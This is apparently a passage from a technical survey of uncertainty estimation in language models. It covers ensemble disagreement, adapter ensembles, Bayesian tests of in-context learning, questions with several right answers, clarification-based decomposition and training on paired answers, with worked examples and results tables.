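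Suppose the next token is certain to be A, and two models give A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with the rest on B. Their average loss is 0.71 nats. Averaging their predictions gives A a probability of 0.5 and reduces the loss to 0.69 nats, so only 0.02 nats of the loss, about 3%, is visible from their disagreement. The mutual information between the choice of model and the token is also 0.02 nats. The models' disagreement doesn't show that both should have been certain of A.

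The main experiments compared 72 sets of public models, ranging from 14 million to 671 billion parameters, on web text from August 2026. They also included smaller models that the researchers trained to predict text one byte at a time. Both parts of the reducible loss shrank as model size N grew, the visible part approximately as N^−γ and the invisible part approximately as N^−α. The table covers families whose members differ mainly in their random seed.

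| Models | Parameters | γ (visible) | α (invisible) | Visible share, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 10.0% to 11.7% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 9.5% to 11.8% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 9.5% to 11.6% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 9.3% to 14.4% |

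Across all the families, γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. For Delphi, making the models ten times larger reduced the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement makes up a larger share of the total. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also calculated mutual information, which declined at similar rates.

The share of reducible loss that disagreement accounts for grows slowly with model size. If the Delphi trends continued, it would reach half only in models more than a million times larger than the largest one tested. The exact shares are uncertain because nobody knows the irreducible loss of human text. The table uses a value at the top of the plausible range. Using a value at the bottom lowers the share for the largest Delphi models from 14.4% to 8.7%. The measured disagreement doesn't depend on this choice.

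The formula from Jain and Bates predicts that mutual information should fall eightfold when the amount of data grows eightfold. In the byte-level models, however, disagreement changed little between 25 and 400 bytes of training text per parameter. Ensembles of language models therefore don't behave like samples from the posterior in that theory, and their disagreement is a poor guide to how much more data of the same kind would help.

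Disagreement can still help rank predictions by how much a better model could improve them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated this reducible loss at individual points in a text by comparing each model with a stronger one, such as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Among the larger public models, disagreement ranked these points better than entropy did. This test, too, would miss any errors that the stronger model shared with the ensemble.

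### Why adapters disagree less

Models that share part of their training disagree less than models trained separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level models together up to some point, then let copies continue on the same remaining data in different orders. If the models share a fraction s of their training, the fraction of the disagreement that disappears is about

0.857 × s^0.445

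Sharing the first half of training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing the first 90% removes about 82%.

Adapters reduce the disagreement further. Pairs of adapters trained from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training disagreed a quarter to a half as much as pairs of full copies trained from the same checkpoint. The formula implies that the full copies keep about 30% of the original disagreement, so the adapters keep 8% to 15%. Even when their rank was increased to half the width of the network, the adapters disagreed less than half as much as the full copies.

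If separately trained models reveal 10% to 15% of the reducible loss, adapters would reveal only about 1% or 2%. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different models, and the adapter experiments used models with at most 170 million parameters. But an adapter ensemble for a real language model starts from a finished model, so its members share even more of their training.

Parameter mutual information measures only disagreement between plausible sets of weights, so even a perfect calculation would miss an error that they all make. Estimates from adapters also miss some of the disagreement, because the adapters cover only a small region around one trained model. Forcing the models apart isn't enough to fix this. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement during training, disagreement rose, but the individual models became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit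 of combining them.

The limit matters most for questions that depend on what the model learned in its original training. If every adapter starts from a model that learned the wrong birthplace for a scientist, and the fine-tuning data never mentions her, all of them will probably repeat the error. Adapter ensembles are better at measuring what the fine-tuning data leaves undecided, such as how to apply a new set of labels. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a study that found good diversity and calibration for adapter ensembles in classification, but that study compared them with other fine-tuned models, not with models trained separately from scratch.

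### Large models as hidden ensembles

Disagreement might also shrink because a large network already averages over many different predictors internally. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case where this is certain. Suppose half of all small models are certain of A and half are certain of B. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of small model is 0.69 nats. If each large model is the average of ten small models, most large models are close to an even split, so the mutual information between the answer and the choice of large model is only 0.05 nats. The rest of the 0.69 nats is now the average entropy of the large models' own predictions.

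Kirsch showed this by grouping 24 image classifiers. As the groups grew from one classifier to twelve, the mutual information between groups fell sharply and became less effective at identifying images from an unfamiliar dataset. Mutual information also fell in ensembles of ordinary networks as Kirsch made the networks wider, although their accuracy hardly changed. But in those ensembles it became slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Mutual information can therefore fall without becoming less useful for ranking.

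Kirsch looked for hidden ensembles by extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide one, using a different subset of its weights for each. These networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. But Kirsch chose the subsets to be as different as possible while still fitting the training data, so the procedure may have created some of the disagreement. The results for larger image models were mixed, and Kirsch presents hidden ensembles as a hypothesis.

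None of these experiments used language models. The decline that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured is consistent with the hypothesis, but it is gradual. They connect it to difficult tokens, on which disagreement falls more slowly as models grow.

### Can one model replace the ensemble?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Many researchers have proposed that it approximates Bayesian inference. If it does, a single model contains an implicit posterior over whatever the examples leave unknown, and one could measure that uncertainty without an ensemble.

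*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests this with the martingale property. When the order of the examples doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's prediction must stay the same on average after it generates further examples from its own predictions and conditions on them, because those examples contain no new information.

Suppose 50 tosses of a coin gave 15 heads. A Bayesian who began by treating every bias as equally likely gives the next toss a 16/52 = 0.308 chance of heads. Adding one imagined toss to the data raises this prediction to 0.321 if the toss is a head and lowers it to 0.302 if it is a tail. The average of these two predictions, weighted by the probability of each imagined result, is still 0.308.

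The average entropy of the prediction does fall, from 0.617 to 0.608 nats, as the Bayesian imagines more tosses and each imagined sequence settles on one particular bias. This fall of about 0.009 nats is the mutual information between the next toss and the coin's unknown bias. One could estimate it for a language model in the same way, by having the model continue the list of examples many times. But if the model's predictions drift as it writes, the fall in entropy doesn't measure this mutual information.

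Falck and colleagues checked whether the average generated value stayed constant and whether each value was as strongly related to distant later values as to the next one. They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4, and compared the results with the range expected from a Bayesian model.

- With 50 coin tosses in the prompt and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the expected range, but GPT-4 often did not. With 100 generated tosses, departures were more common.
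- With 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and 50 generated ones, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the expected range.
- With short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from it.

They also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin fell as the prompt grew longer. It fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and closer to that rate for Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model.

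These results rule out an exact Bayesian account for the models and tasks tested, because no prior could produce predictions that drift on average when the order of the data doesn't matter. An approximate account may still hold over short stretches. The models are several generations old, and the tasks are much simpler than answering questions. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin test, so newer base models and assistants might also differ.

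### Which estimates are about the parameters?

When calculated over whole answers, the ensemble estimator always gives the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. Whether this is also information about the parameters depends on how the models were chosen.

| Method | What varies | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Weighting of the training data, and the seed | Parameter mutual information, if the assumptions of the proof hold |
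| Separate training runs | The seed | Dependence on which training run produced the model |
| Adapter ensembles and distributions | The adapter weights | Uncertainty left by fine-tuning, with the pretrained weights fixed |
| Random noise | Weights around one model | Sensitivity to noise of a chosen size |
| Draft models | Which small model answers | Disagreement among the drafts, plus their distance from the large model |
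| In-context learning | Imagined further examples | Uncertainty about the examples in the prompt, if the model passes the martingale test |

The bootstrap estimate best deserves to be called parameter mutual information, but it takes many training runs, and its proof doesn't cover the effects of random seeds, which dominated in practice. Separate training runs are the best available substitute for a model's original training. They sample weights that the training procedure could have produced, though not necessarily in proportion to their posterior probability.

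Adapter methods estimate the mutual information between the answer and the adapter's parameters, given the pretrained model, so calling the result the model's epistemic uncertainty overstates it. Adding noise to the weights would measure that uncertainty only if the training data determined the noise's size and shape, as in a Laplace approximation. The total computed from draft models is a mutual information only if the average draft model matches the average large model. In-context learning methods measure uncertainty about an unknown feature of the data in the prompt rather than about the network's weights. Varying the prompt's wording measures how much the answer depends on that wording.

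## What happens when a question has several right answers?

Most of the tests described so far used questions with one right answer. But a question asking for one component of the fire triangle has three, because the triangle consists of the three things a fire needs: heat, fuel and oxygen. A model that has learned this might give each answer a third of the time, which gives an answer entropy of 1.10 nats. The entropy would be the same for a model that hasn't learned it and splits its probability evenly among three wrong answers.

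Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined whether entropy and mutual information still show what a model knows in such cases. They start from the cross-entropy between the true distribution of answers, r, and the model's distribution, p:

H(r‖p) = H(r) + KL(r‖p)

They define aleatoric uncertainty as the first term, the entropy of the true distribution, and epistemic uncertainty as the second, the model's divergence from that distribution.

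Parameter mutual information measures how much plausible models differ from their average, so it is zero for a model with fixed weights. KL(r‖p) measures how far a model's distribution p is from the true distribution r, so it can be large even when the weights are fixed, but calculating it requires knowing r.

### Why entropy works when one answer is right

If only one answer, y*, is right, H(r) is zero and the divergence is −ln p(y*), the surprisal of the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that entropy then limits this surprisal in two ways.

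High entropy limits the probability of every answer, including the right one. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the entropy is 1.5 nats. If one answer had a probability above 0.62, the entropy would be below 1.5 nats, even if the other nine were equally likely. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 0.62 and a surprisal of at least 0.48 nats. The limit loosens as the number of possible answers grows. With 1,000 possible answers, the maximum probability rises to 0.85 and the minimum surprisal falls to 0.17 nats.

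Low entropy is usually safe if the model does well on average. When the entropy is at most 0.325 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is right, its surprisal is at most 0.11 nats. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1 and a surprisal of at least 2.30 nats. Such costly errors can't be common if the average surprisal of the right answers, L, is small. With L = 0.2 nats, they can make up at most 0.2/2.30, or 8.7%, of all questions. If 80% of the questions have low entropy, at least 89% of those have the right answer on top. In general,

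P( −ln p(y*) ≤ −ln γ | H(p) ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − L / [ −ln(1 − γ) × P(H(p) ≤ δ) ]

where γ is the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ.

L must be the average loss on the questions being asked, so a low loss on ordinary web text is not enough. If L were 2 nats in the example, the formula would guarantee nothing. The guarantee also applies only to the set of questions as a whole, so it doesn't help identify which confident answers are wrong.

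Both arguments also apply to ensembles. The mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so a high value again limits the probability of the right answer. If the individual models are mostly confident and right, the mutual information is close to that entropy, and it is usually safe to trust an answer when the value is low, too.

### The same output can be perfect or badly wrong

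When a question has several right answers, both guarantees fail. The model that names heat, fuel and oxygen equally often has high entropy but no divergence from an even three-way split. A model that gives "heat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.11 nats, but its divergence from the even split is 1.98 nats.

Tomov and colleagues prove that replacing entropy with another function of the model's output can't solve the problem in general. For any distribution p over K answers, the true distribution might equal p, in which case the divergence is zero. But it might also be that only the answer with the lowest probability under p is right. The divergence is then at least ln K, because the lowest of K probabilities can't exceed 1/K. Entropy, the top answer's probability and every other function of p have the same value in both cases.

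This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out that entropy tracks the divergence on typical questions with several answers. Entropy might do so if, for example, models usually spread their probability much more widely when they have learned nothing about the question. Even when only one answer is right, the output alone doesn't show whether the model's answer is correct, yet entropy is useful there because good models are seldom confidently wrong.

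The meaning of a model's entropy depends on how many answers are right. If a question is known to have ten equally right answers, high entropy is a good sign, because low entropy would mean that the model gives most of them little probability. If only one answer is right, low entropy is the good sign instead.

Tomov and colleagues give the example of an ensemble whose models are each certain of a different answer. If the true distribution is an even split among those answers, the mutual information is as high as it can be, even though the average of the models' predictions is exactly right. But the theorem concerns only that average. Each model is far from the truth, and the high mutual information is a correct sign that a developer who deploys just one of them will get a distorted distribution. The opposite failure, in which every model always answers "heat", is harder to excuse because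 the mutual information is zero while the average is as distorted as its members.

### Building true distributions from Wikipedia

To test this on real models, Tomov and colleagues needed true distributions for questions with several answers. They estimated them from how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia, in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question so that it asked for a single answer, and picked out a keyword.
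2. A search found the passages that contained both the keyword and a candidate answer, among about 65 million passages in total.
3. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the fact. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple, for instance, doesn't state that he founded it.
4. Each answer's share of the confirmed passages became its probability.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. For "one princess in *Frozen*", they were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, or probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The two resulting datasets, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions), are named after the collections that supplied their questions.

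The experiment used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with 30 sampled answers per question. The score is the probability that a measure gives the higher value to whichever of two questions has the larger divergence, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of scores over the six models, or over two ensembles in the last row.

| Measure | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
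|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely text | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe of hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

On MAQA*, semantic entropy was only slightly better than chance, and the ensemble was no better. Scores fell less on AmbigQA*, where many of the questions have true distributions with almost no entropy. Tomov and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the true distribution and found that scores fell as that entropy rose. For the most ambiguous questions, many scores fell below 0.5, as expected from the argument about ten equally right answers.

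Iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several answers, did no better. It puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's answers change, on the assumption that they will change little if the model has learned the subject. But models often repeat a suggestion just because it is in the prompt.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. Among base versions of Gemma 3, the score for semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.78 with 1 billion parameters to 0.93 with 27 billion, while on MAQA* it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the right answers, so their high entropy does reflect a lack of knowledge. The problem may well be worse for stronger models, although AmbigQA* showed no such trend and the researchers tested only one model family this way.

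### How far can one trust the word counts?

The choice of text collection made little difference. With counts from two other collections, RedPajama and the Pile, the score for semantic entropy with Gemma 3 12B stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA* and between 0.60 and 0.66 on AmbigQA*. Models tended to be closer to the estimated distributions when the counts were higher, which suggests the counts are related to what models learn.

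All three collections assume that an answer is more probable if people mention it more often. But Elsa and Anna can be equally correct answers even if people mention Elsa twice as often. Tomov and colleagues use the example of medication for type 2 diabetes, but how often Wikipedia mentions a drug is a poor guide to how often a doctor should prescribe it. They concede that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies, even with unlimited data.

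Errors in the counts could also lower the scores, since no measure can predict the part of a divergence that is noise. Tomov and colleagues tested for this by allowing for more uncertainty in the true distributions, and the score on MAQA* fell from 0.55 to 0.50. They regard this as support for their findings, but if extra noise lowers the score, noise already in the counts may have lowered it too.

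Two details of the calculation add to the doubt. If one of the right answers never appears in the model's 30 samples, the program gives it a probability of 0.01. For a model that always says "heat", this makes the divergence from an even split 2.0 nats, but a floor of 0.001 would make it 3.5. The printed formula for the model's distribution also adds an answer's probability again each time the answer appears in the sample, a mistake described earlier. A model that says "Elsa" 67% of the time would appear to say it 80% of the time, so a perfect match would have a divergence of 0.05 nats instead of 0. That is too small to explain the collapse, though the distortion grows when one answer has many wordings and another has few.

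The ensemble result doesn't show how several training runs of one model would have done. The ensembles combined Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which differ in size, design and training data, so they aren't plausible weights for one model, as parameter mutual information requires. Each may tend to favour a different right answer. Instruction-tuned models in particular gave a single answer to most questions, even ambiguous ones. If three models always answered heat, fuel and oxygen respectively, their mutual information would be ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three models. The ensembles weren't simply poor, since they did very well on TriviaQA.

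### Is the answer right, or is the distribution right?

Under Tomov and colleagues' definition, a model that always answers "heat" when asked for a component of the fire triangle is badly wrong, even though that answer would satisfy someone who wanted just one component. The definition suits a user who needs the whole range of possibilities, such as a doctor considering several diagnoses, but not one who needs only one right answer.

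Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. In each set, the first question has one right answer, the second has several, and the third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for more. Five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, answered the questions. GPT-5 judged the answers, and counted a reply to the third question as right only if it asked for clarification. The study used the score from *LM-Polygraph*, where 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random and 1 is perfect.

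| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Answer log-probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures in the study did worse on questions with several right answers, but semantic entropy remained far better than random rejection. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on those with one right answer, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. If a model divides its probability evenly among N right answers, each has a surprisal of ln N, and some right answers look as uncertain as wrong ones. Two right answers add only 0.69 nats, while a guessing model may spread its probability over many more answers. This may be why entropy remains useful for spotting wrong answers even though it indicates little about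 how closely the model's distribution matches the true one.

Stated confidence fell furthest on average. It collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B but remained competitive for GPT-4.1. None of the five models was a reasoning model.

Goloburda and colleagues conclude that estimates of uncertainty are too high when a question has several right answers and too low when it is vague. The models hardly ever asked for clarification of a vague question. They settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so their estimated uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

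The difference affects how to interpret the results on AmbigQA*. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains that an ambiguous question in the original AmbigQA comes with several rewritten versions, each with its own answer. The answers therefore belong to different readings of the question. Tomov and colleagues say they are interested in ambiguity that no clarification could remove, and by that standard MAQA* is the better test.

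### Clarifying the question in several ways

If a question has several readings, one can write them out and see whether the answers differ. Hou and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, explain how it works. A language model writes several clarifications, C, of the question, and the model under test answers each one several times. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

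H(Y|X) = E_C[ H(Y|X,C) ] + I(Y;C|X)

This is the formula for ensembles with clarifications in place of weights, but the aleatoric and epistemic labels are swapped. The mutual information counts as aleatoric because it comes from the ambiguity of the question, and the entropy that remains after clarification counts as epistemic.

Suppose someone asks who has won the most World Series in baseball. The model always answers "the New York Yankees" if the question is about teams and "Yogi Berra" if it is about players. If both readings are equally likely, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all from the ambiguity. Clarification can't help when the question asks for one element of the fire triangle, because heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct under any reading. If the model gives each answer equally often, the method would count all 1.10 nats as epistemic uncertainty, even though none of it comes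 from missing knowledge.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to the label "aleatoric", because the method's purpose is to prompt a question to the user that would reduce this uncertainty. They propose measuring the information gained from any added context, such as a clarification, a worked example or an observation:

H(Y|X) − E_C[ H(Y|X,C) ]

On this view, uncertainty that the available context can remove is epistemic, and the rest is effectively aleatoric. The same quantity can help a chatbot choose what to ask. In the baseball example, asking "Do you mean a team or a player?" would gain 0.69 nats of information, while asking about the user's favourite stadium would gain none. The paper argues for a framework and does not test how well the resulting numbers work.

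For the difference to be a mutual information, its first term, H(Y|X), must be calculated by averaging the answer distributions over all the contexts and then taking the entropy of the result. A model's answers to the question without clarification may not match that average. If the model reads the baseball question as being about teams and always answers "the New York Yankees", its entropy without clarification is zero, and so is the difference, although the question is ambiguous. Goloburda and colleagues found that models commonly behave this way.

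Walha and colleagues keep the clarifications but allow for degrees of similarity between answers. Their method, spectral uncertainty, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications of the question.
2. The model under test answers each one ten times.
3. A separate model turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The program calculates the von Neumann entropy of the similarities, as *Kernel Language Entropy* does, once for all the answers together and once for each clarification.
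5. The average within clarifications is the epistemic part, and the rest of the total is the aleatoric part.

The aleatoric part can't be negative, but its size depends on how one measures similarity.

The table gives AUROCs for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. AmbigInst is an artificial set of instructions.

| Measure | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
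|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Clarification ensemble | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral uncertainty | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

Both clarification-based methods did better than semantic entropy. Spectral uncertainty's advantage over the older method is clear on AmbigInst but uncertain on AmbigQA, where the test had only 200 questions.

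Walha and colleagues also used total uncertainty to detect wrong answers. On TriviaQA with Phi-4, their method had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.847 for semantic entropy. The comparison is uneven because their method used up to 100 answers and clarifications from a stronger model, while semantic entropy used ten answers. They didn't separately test the epistemic part, which should show what the model doesn't know.

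*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) also evaluates measures of aleatoric uncertainty by how well they detect ambiguous inputs, including questions about images and requests for database searches. These tests show only whether a measure ranks ambiguous inputs above clear ones, so a measure could do well on them and still give the wrong amount of uncertainty.

### Training on pairs of answers

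The theorem about outputs assumes access only to the model's distribution over single answers. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, avoid this limitation by collecting two independent answers to each question and training the model to predict the first, then the second given the first. Seeing the first answer improves the model's prediction of the second if the model hasn't already learned the true distribution, and otherwise adds no information.

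Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5. It may know that the coin is fair, in which case seeing one head leaves its prediction for the next toss at 0.5. Or the coin may come from a mixture in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, and the model can't tell them apart. After one head, the coin is probably of the first kind, and the probability of a second head rises to 0.82. Johnson and colleagues turn this change into an estimate of the model's error:

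V(y|x) = p(y|x) × [ p(second answer is y | x, first answer is y) − p(y|x) ]

V is zero for the fair coin. For the mixture, it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the squared gap between the model's prediction of 0.5 and the true probability of 0.9 or 0.1. V provably equals this squared gap on average if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated.

The score for an answer y is the ratio p(y|x) / p(second answer is y | x, first answer is y), which is 1 if the model's probability for y is exactly right. One minus the average score is an upper limit on how often the model produces answers that the true source would never give. This works for the fire triangle, where a clarification does not, because seeing someone else's answer doesn't change the predictions of a model that knows all three components.

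The first test used small photographs, some of them hard to make out, that more than 50 people had labelled. The table compares each method's predicted average squared error with the actual error. The harder version of the test has extra classes and scrambled pixels.

| Method | Original: predicted | Original: actual | Harder: predicted | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
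| Trained on pairs (best version) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate didn't change when its actual error almost tripled, whereas the estimate from pairs was nearly exact both times.

The evidence for text comes from a model with only 19 million parameters. Johnson and colleagues trained it to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number" or the digit's name spelled out, so every request had several right answers. The share of false statements was generally just below the predicted limit. The share left after filtering by the new score was similar to or lower than the share left after filtering by log-probability or by clusters of meaning. But the score sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for some malformed texts it reached 10,000 or more.

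Using this method for a large language model would require two independent answers to each of many questions. Ordinary text rarely supplies them, and when it does contain two answers, one writer may have copied the other. The model would then learn to repeat the first answer even when it knew the true distribution, and would appear to know less than it does. The method also measures how far the model is from what the people who answered would say, so a model that faithfully reproduces a common misconception counts as well informed.

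Two answers determine the variance of the true probability but not its whole distribution. For example, a mixture in which 32% of the coins always land heads, 32% always land tails and 36% are fair has the same average and variance as the mixture of 0.9 and 0.1 coins, so pairs of tosses have the same distribution in both. But the average entropy of a coin is 0.25 nats in the new mixture and 0.33 in the old one. Four tosses per coin would distinguish them.

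*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea to k independent answers per question. Its models predict a mixture of possible answer distributions. If this prediction is calibrated in the paper's sense, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all questions for which the model makes the same prediction. The method can also check and correct existing ensembles if someone collects the k answers. Ahdritz and colleagues tested it on image classification, where an extra label takes a person a few seconds, but an independent written answer to a difficult question would take much longer.
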